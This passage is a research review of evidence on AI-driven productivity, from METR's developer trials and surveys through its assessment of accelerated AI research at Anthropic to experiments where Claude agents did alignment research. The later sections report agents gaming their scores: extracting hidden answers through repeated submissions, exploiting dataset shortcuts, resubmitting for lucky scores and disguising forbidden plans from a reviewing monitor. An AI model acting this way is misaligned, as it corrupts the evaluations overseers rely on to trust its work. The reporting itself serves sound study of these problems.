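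Other problems had less predictable effects. Some developers abandoned tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, could not easily say how long each task had taken.

Even perfect data from these two trials would not show how long the lag is. By the second trial, the developers had both better models and more practice, and the trials cannot separate the two effects. To measure the lag, researchers would have to keep people working with one model and see how long they took to benefit from it. But most participants would probably want to switch to a newer model before such a study ended. METR's published estimates had a similar problem, because the tools kept changing while it collected and analyzed the data.

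METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person works entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop people from choosing which tasks to keep out of the study, but it would make recruitment even harder. No later randomized trial seems to have settled how much developers gain from current agents.

### Asking people instead

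Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

The difference arises because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a website in four hours of a 40-hour week, and the website would have taken 120 hours by hand. If AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher has worked 3.9 times as fast. But the researcher would not have built the website without AI, and it may add little to the research. For this reason, METR advises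 AI companies such as Anthropic to ask about value when they survey their staff.

Even the answers about value may be too high. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of METR's first trial, in which AI made developers slower. The median answer for March 2026 was 2 times, and respondents expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If the respondents exaggerated as much as the developers in the trial apparently did, the true figure for March 2025 would be 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84. The same correction reduces the 2026 figure to about 1.3 times. This calculation is rough because the two groups did different work and people may have become better or worse at judging AI since then.

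METR found other reasons to be cautious about the reported gains. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have lowered their answers because they knew about the trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate.

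Self-reported gains can be higher than those measured in timed trials for several reasons. Survey respondents have to imagine a month of work without AI, which many have not experienced for a long time. Some developers in the first trial said AI made the work less tiring, and they may have confused less effort with less time. Most experiments also tested older tools than the surveys asked about, so part of the difference could be real improvement in the tools.

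The two methods also attract different people. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The second trial lost some of the keenest AI users. The survey therefore likely overestimates the benefit of AI tools, while the trial likely underestimates it.

Records of actual use avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. METR (2026) also examined transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that Claude Code had cut the time for the tasks they gave it by factors of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the staff's overall gain, which was probably much smaller because people tend to give an agent the tasks it can do quickly and still have to do the rest of their work.

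None of these samples can show whether safety researchers benefit later than capabilities researchers. The trials studied software developers, who could rely on tests and reviewers to judge when a task was done. The survey included researchers but did not report separate figures for those working on alignment. METR's staff, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, are the closest group to safety researchers, but their answers could be low because of the work they do or because they knew about the earlier trial. Estimating the difference in lag would require giving safety and capabilities researchers the same model at the same time and following them for months.

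### More code, but not as much more software

Speeding up individual tasks does not speed up a whole project by the same amount. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* describes research from October 2026 in which developers with AI tools produced more than three times as much code but released only 30 percent more software, because people still had to check, test and launch it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a study by Demirer and colleagues that likewise found smaller gains for projects and releases than for individual code changes. The study also found that more applications appeared in software marketplaces, but total use of applications did not rise.

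These numbers fit Amdahl's law. If writing code takes a share *s* of the work on a release and becomes three times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/3).

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 35 percent. So the result is what one would expect if writing code made up about a third of the work and nothing else got faster. It could also mean that some of the additional code was not worth releasing.

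The other two thirds may be harder to speed up in research. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a physicist who found an invalid physical calculation in an AI agent's program that had passed its numerical tests. A programmer without the physicist's training might have accepted the program.

Studies measure different things, so their results are hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures in research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support one answer for every setting. Much of the evidence also comes from older kinds of tools. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists well-known results, such as a productivity gain of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, rising to 34 percent for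 beginners, and notes that all of them come from tools that complete text or hold a conversation. An agent that works alone for hours may save more time but also leave more work to check.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI range from about a quarter to more than two thirds, depending mainly on the question and who answers it. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the results, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, breaks them down by firm size. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, surveys both businesses and workers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis,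 2026) uses payments recorded by Ramp, which issues business credit cards.

| Group | Date | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses of all sizes | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees | October 2026 release | 40.7% | Willison |
| British businesses with 10 or more employees | June 2026 | 35% | ONS |
| British workers, for work or education | May–June 2026 | 55% | ONS |
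| Firms in four countries, according to executives | Early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | September 2026 | Over 50% | Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis |

The wording of a single survey can also change. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. With the new question, the share of all American businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to the 24.6 percent in the table.

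Firms that use AI mostly use it lightly. The share of British businesses using AI nearly tripled from 12 percent in late 2023, but the average number of AI technologies each used rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. About their own use, 10 percent of these businesses said it was extensive. In the United States, the Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

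### What firms gain and what they say is in the way

Workers report productivity gains from AI more often than executives do. *Study: 65% of US Workers Say AI Has Improved Their Productivity* (Cawley, 2026) cites a Gallup poll from May in which about two thirds of American workers said AI had made them more productive. But when Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

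Both groups could be right. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If everyone in a firm did the same and got twice as much done in that time, output would rise by at most 1.5 hours' worth in a 40-hour week, or just under 4 percent. Managers could easily miss a gain of that size among three years of other changes. The productivity J-curve might also hide some gains, because unrecorded spending on training and redesign at first makes productivity look too low. However, the Productivity Institute reports that only one organization in four has changed how it works to take advantage of AI, so most firms have probably not spent much on redesign.

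*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds that AI adoption and labor productivity have tended to rise together in Europe. The study comes from an association of chambers of commerce, and causation could run in either direction, since Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that were already more productive were more likely to use AI.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Businesses have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of American businesses expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21 percent were, according to a government comparison described by TechInformed. Businesses seem to be worse at predicting what they will get from AI, because early adopters' reasons for using it did not consistently match what later happened in their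 industries.

Such surveys also don't measure the lag for any particular ability. Three years without a visible gain don't establish a lag of at least three years, because models acquired many of their useful abilities during that time, and nobody asked the executives which of those abilities their firms had tried to use.

Firms report much the same obstacles that factory owners once faced. The barrier British businesses most often reported to the ONS was a lack of expertise, followed by cost, and in earlier research they also had trouble finding a use for AI. But 41 percent reported no barriers, so some firms may not see much reason to adopt it. A British Chambers of Commerce survey from December, described in Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026), found savings in staff time but also financial, technical and workforce barriers, particularly for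 smaller firms.

For *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*, Peck (2026) spoke to executives who thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. A consultant told her that AI had made it faster to write code but not to work out what to do with it. Some companies are also holding back because they fear being responsible for an agent's mistakes. A bank, for example, could be liable if an agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer did not want.

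## Evidence from inside an AI company on how fast AI speeds up its research

A company that makes AI models should find it easier to use them than a bank would. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check either number, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

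### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and occupied the equivalent of two or three full-time METR employees. Anthropic did not pay METR, apart from giving it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with employees and a review of internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The benchmark scores included those of unreleased models. METR did not ask to try these models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it relied on the company's records and on what employees said.

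Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic removed material including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

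METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could later lose access to AI companies if it criticized redactions.

### Twice the earlier pace

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

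The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Given all its evidence, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

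The case for a faster trend is weaker without the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained that model with more compute than its usual trend would predict. If so, progress could slow again with later models. METR's scores for later models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

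A one-time jump and a steeper trend could both have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the LessWrong forum, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. In that case, part of the factor of 1.9 was a one-time gain.

The index also measures only tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top score on many of them. Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look larger.

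### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's 80 percent is a subjective estimate. It means roughly that if Anthropic's staff lost their AI tools, progress would fall from twice the old rate to about 1.15 times (if the causes multiply) or 1.2 times (if they add). METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Employees disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

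AI was still mainly helping people do research. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor.

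This is a serious objection to the 80 percent, though not to the doubling. It fits METR's own view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR's reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause are redacted, and the public scores cannot settle the matter, because either AI or reasoning training could produce a single straight line that is steeper than before. If AI's contribution keeps growing, the line should bend upwards again, which would not be expected from reasoning training alone.

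The attribution matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that it had exceeded that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

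### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

If overall progress has doubled, the researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Let *a* be the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and let *S* be the speedup in overall progress. Algorithmic progress then has to be faster by a factor of

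*m* = 1 + (*S* − 1) ÷ *a*.

When *S* is 2, *m* is 2.5 if algorithms used to provide two thirds of progress and 3 if they provided half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it AI caused.

Researchers also need processors to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

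*U*ᵅ × *K*¹⁻ᵅ,

where *U* is research labor, *K* is compute for experiments and *α* is the weight of labor. If the two matter equally, *α* is one half. With experiment compute on its old trend, labor must rise by *m*², which is 4 to 9.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose labor and experiment compute both had to double every year just to keep algorithmic progress steady. After three months at 2.5 times the old pace, researchers have made 7.5 months' worth of progress, which puts them 4.5 months ahead. Both inputs now need to be 2^(4.5/12), or 1.3, times their old trend. If compute stays on trend, labor has to compensate by rising by a factor of 1.3², or about 1.7. Multiplied by the original 6.25, this gives 10.5.

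Cotra's estimate is also about 10, though she calls it very uncertain. In the example, six months at the faster pace would raise the requirement to almost 18.

A tenfold uplift in research labor means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day, with thinking, reading and discussion sped up as much as coding. Giving each researcher a team of ten would usually achieve less, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done per hour as one.

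### Changing the assumptions

The weight of labor matters most. The table shows the labor uplift needed before any allowance for diminishing returns:

| Weight of labor (*α*) | Algorithmic progress 2× faster | 2.5× faster | 3× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 39 | 81 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The required uplift soon becomes implausibly large if experiments are the main constraint, but a factor of 3 or 4 is enough if good ideas and quick implementation matter more.

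The starting figure for overall progress matters almost as much. If *α* is one half and algorithms provided two thirds of past progress, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 implies a labor uplift of 2.1 to 16. METR credits AI with only part of the acceleration, a factor of about 1.7, which implies an uplift of 4.2.

Compute for experiments may have departed from its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can also shift processors between training and experiments. AI may help researchers choose better experiments or write code that wastes less processor time. If effective experiment compute were 1.5 times what the old trend would have given, the required labor uplift would fall from 6.25 to about 4.2.

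The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that extra labor can always make up for scarce compute. Under a stricter formula that gives both equal weight, the pace would be 2 ÷ (1/*U* + 1/*K*). With *K* fixed at 1, the pace could never more than double, however large *U* became. If algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast, either labor can replace compute more easily than the stricter formula assumes or Anthropic's experiments have become more efficient.

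Finally, the derivation assumes the index measures training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If Anthropic has become better at training models for the kinds of tasks in the index, scores could rise twice as fast without models improving equally on other tasks.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Cotra notes that her answer is close to what Anthropic's employees say. In October, their average estimate was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The numbers come from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

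In *wunan's Shortform*, wunan discusses an Anthropic document in which heavy users of a previous model reported a median productivity uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, and suspects that they overestimated their gains. With Mythos Preview, the reported figure was 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that Anthropic would give up AI entirely if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, and calls an uplift that large very unlikely.

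These figures may not form a trend, since the groups and probably the questions differed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer choices were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR's developer trial had also shown that people can badly misjudge whether AI is saving them time.

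Anthropic also counts the code its engineers write, although coding is only part of their job. In the second quarter of 2026, they contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR used several standard economic models to convert the increase in code into research labor. In all of them, the uplift from coding agents was more than twofold, provided that each line of code was as useful as before and the code was no wordier (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

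The agreement between Cotra's estimate of 10 and the employees' estimate of 12 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's assumptions could easily have produced 4 or 20, and employees who overestimate their gains by half would report 12 if the true figure were 8. The evidence supports a large uplift in research labor at Anthropic, probably well above 2, but it isn't strong enough to support a particular number.

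### Forecasts built on the assessment

The AI Futures Project used METR's figures to revise its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast in November. This is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74, the factor if AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the project's most aggressive, had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4 percent.

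Forecasters can subtract 1 from an uplift before extrapolating it. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the amount above 1 is AI's contribution, which can grow exponentially from almost nothing. One version of the project's model uses an uplift to overall progress of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The amount above 1 therefore grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, a factor of 3.5. If it grew by the same factor again by May 2027, it would reach 2.45, and progress would be 3.45 times as fast as without AI. If the whole uplift instead grew by the same ratio as it did from 1.2 to 1.7, it would reach only 2.4.

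A small error in the first figure changes the result greatly. If the May figure were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the same extrapolation would give 5.9, and if it were 1.4, it would give 2.2. METR's estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish between these May figures.

The project mainly forecasts the arrival of a *superhuman AI researcher*, roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Its methods give these dates:

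| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

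The authors together now forecast such a system in 2027. This is a large change, because in August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several of the methods leave out the further speedup that better AI would bring, so they could predict progress that is too slow. But most of them depend on the same few numbers from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. The biggest weakness is again the estimate of how much of the doubling AI caused. If AI caused 30 percent of it instead of 80, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.23, about the level the model assumes for May. The project's researchers also could not establish why their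 model had been so far off, which is a reason to doubt the corrected version.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts do not match records of real work. He looks at the length of task that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. Estimates of this length based on the capabilities index are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence against using a fixed rate to convert index scores into the length of real projects, and it makes the early dates for replacing researchers less likely. It is weaker evidence about current speedups, because an AI that handles only short tasks can still save a researcher most of the day if there are enough of those tasks.

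Others had expected a result like METR's. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 from six weeks earlier already gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5.

### A short lag for capabilities research

According to METR, AI was one of several causes of faster progress in late 2025 and the main cause by October 2026. If that is right, Anthropic began to get large gains from its own models within months, whereas factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors. These gains probably appear late in the index, because when a researcher finds a better training method with Claude's help, scores rise only after Anthropic has trained a model with it.

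The lag was longer for some abilities than for others. Claude passed the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming in early 2025, but people at Anthropic were still supplying most of the ideas in mid-2026. Much of the gain seems to have come from implementing and running experiments, where researchers can often see quickly whether the code works. METR did not date individual abilities, so its assessment doesn't show how long each one went unused.

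This evidence also comes from one company, which has early access to its own models and plenty of processors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That would suggest a short lag for the next models too, but Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

METR doesn't estimate how fast Anthropic's safety research is going. Its headline figure concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks. The assessment was originally going to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much of its research AI performs,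 how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute. None of these would directly measure the speed of safety research.

Cotra's formula can also be applied to safety research. If safety researchers also had ten times the labor, with unchanged compute and the same equal weights on labor and compute, they would work about 3.2 (√10) times as fast, before accounting for diminishing returns. The speedup may be smaller if AI is worse at work that people find hard to check, or if the company gives the extra processors to other teams.

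## Tests of AI agents on alignment research and other open-ended research

Anthropic published experiments in April and August 2026 in which Claude agents worked on alignment problems with little human help. In both, the agents' methods beat those of human researchers. But the experimenters had deliberately chosen problems on which a computer could score every attempt. AI agents have done much worse on research tasks that people have to judge.

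### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Some of their feedback will then be wrong, and a system that copied it would be no better than its teachers. Weak-to-strong training, also called *weak-to-strong supervision*, lets researchers study this problem now. A weak model labels a set of examples in place of a human, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The researchers know the true answers but use them only to measure the result.

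They usually report the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (*s* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*).

Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and *c* is the accuracy it would reach by training on the true answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent with the true answers. If it reaches 65 percent with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. If it reaches 79 percent, the PGR is 0.95. A negative PGR means the strong model ended up worse than its teacher.

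In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small Alibaba models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

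Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had an isolated workspace and the code for the human-tuned methods. They could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. The run cost about $18,000.

If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, their labor would have cost $16,800, so the agents got a much better result for roughly the same money. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers had only tuned existing ones.

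Most of the agents' ideas were simple and intuitive, but a few struck the researchers as alien. One of these methods checked which examples had similar internal representations in the strong model. If the teacher had labeled an example differently from its neighbors, the label was probably wrong. The strong model trained only on the more trustworthy half of the examples, and the method reached 0.75. Several ideas that the researchers had expected to fail also worked. The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and Wen and colleagues report that this took far less time than inventing the methods would have. At least for these methods, Leike was right that judging an idea is easier than having one.

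The agents also needed little guidance. In development runs, they did worse with a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than without one, because it kept them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one. It helped to give each agent a different vague hint, such as to look at the model's internals or to reweight the data. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but according to Anthropic they still reached almost three times the human score.

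### Transfer and cheating

The 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on that test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets, where people could retune the settings but not change the method. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code, still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the strong model worse on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses from before training, which were less accurate for code.

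The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training systems. It improved the model by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it was one that scored 0.78 in the original test. Wen and colleagues suspect that they caused the failure by asking Claude to choose between two answers without letting it reason first, which may not have elicited its best judgments. In this case, a method that worked on small models was not enough to improve a production model.

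Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the math data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and told the strong model to pick that answer, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained the same model with many random starting values, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next model.

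Agents worked out true answers from their scores, even though the researchers had removed those answers from the agents' workspaces. An agent changed its prediction on only one example and submitted both versions. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

The researchers found and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Harder test questions did not expose all the shortcuts, because some of the same patterns appeared in them.

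Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting flaws. This fits their own experiment, in which nine agents could produce methods faster than five researchers could close loopholes. It is less certain that alignment research as a whole has reached this point, because for many problems nobody has a good enough score to start with.

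Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because progress on it might help with those problems. If agents found a method that worked in every field, developers could use it to train other agents to judge research that people find hard to check. The results on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest the agents have not found one yet.

### Ten kinds of alignment failure

In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave agents a more practical job. The agents had to reduce bad behavior in existing models, one kind at a time:

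| Failure | Behavior the agents tried to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that uses a trick to get past safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Saying something the model itself treats as false |
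| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed methods in parallel. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method, so it could not invent a rationale after seeing the result. Another copy of the model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. Each agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, got a score, and tried again. A run could last up to 48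 hours.

On each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that their method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so agents could not score well if they neglected any benchmark. For example, a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

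The agents found a working method for each of the ten failures. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they reduced the bad behavior in simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains did not carry over to new tests. The agents' success therefore depended partly on people having already built several good benchmarks for each failure.

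### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested with the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

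On deception, the agents closed on average 85 percent of the gap, while ideas from six researchers closed 20 percent. The difference between the best methods on each side was smaller, with Anthropic stating that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

The researchers could not see how their idea performed and improve it, while the agents could try again about 150 times, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Reporting the best of so many attempts also makes the agents look better than they are. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The results on unseen benchmarks are better evidence, because the agents could not use those results to choose their method.

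Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This is some evidence that the agents did not need help choosing what to try, although they relied on earlier human work. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used a published technique in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. Skipping the literature survey lowered the sycophancy score from 29 to 21 percent, but this comparison used only one run of each kind.

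A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from a flagged attempt. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might miss more cheating if future agents did.

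In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Its best method used only about 2,400 training examples. This result on a production model is better than the one in April. But the agent was optimizing directly for the audit that measured its success, while Anthropic's own training also has to prevent problems outside these ten categories. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

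### Why these problems suited agents

The August study used failures that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these with alignment problems that have no such measure, like finding out what a model knows but does not say. They also considered the work relatively safe to hand over to agents, because benchmarks measured whether a fix worked. When only people can judge the results, they could miss an agent's mistake, and an unsafe model could look safe.

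The experiments were also short. Five agents working in parallel can test 150 methods in 15 hours if each method needs half an hour of training. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on its own for two days, the same number of tests would take 60 days. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to take this long to appear, and worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities. Agents also have no score to improve when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it.

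### Work that people have to judge

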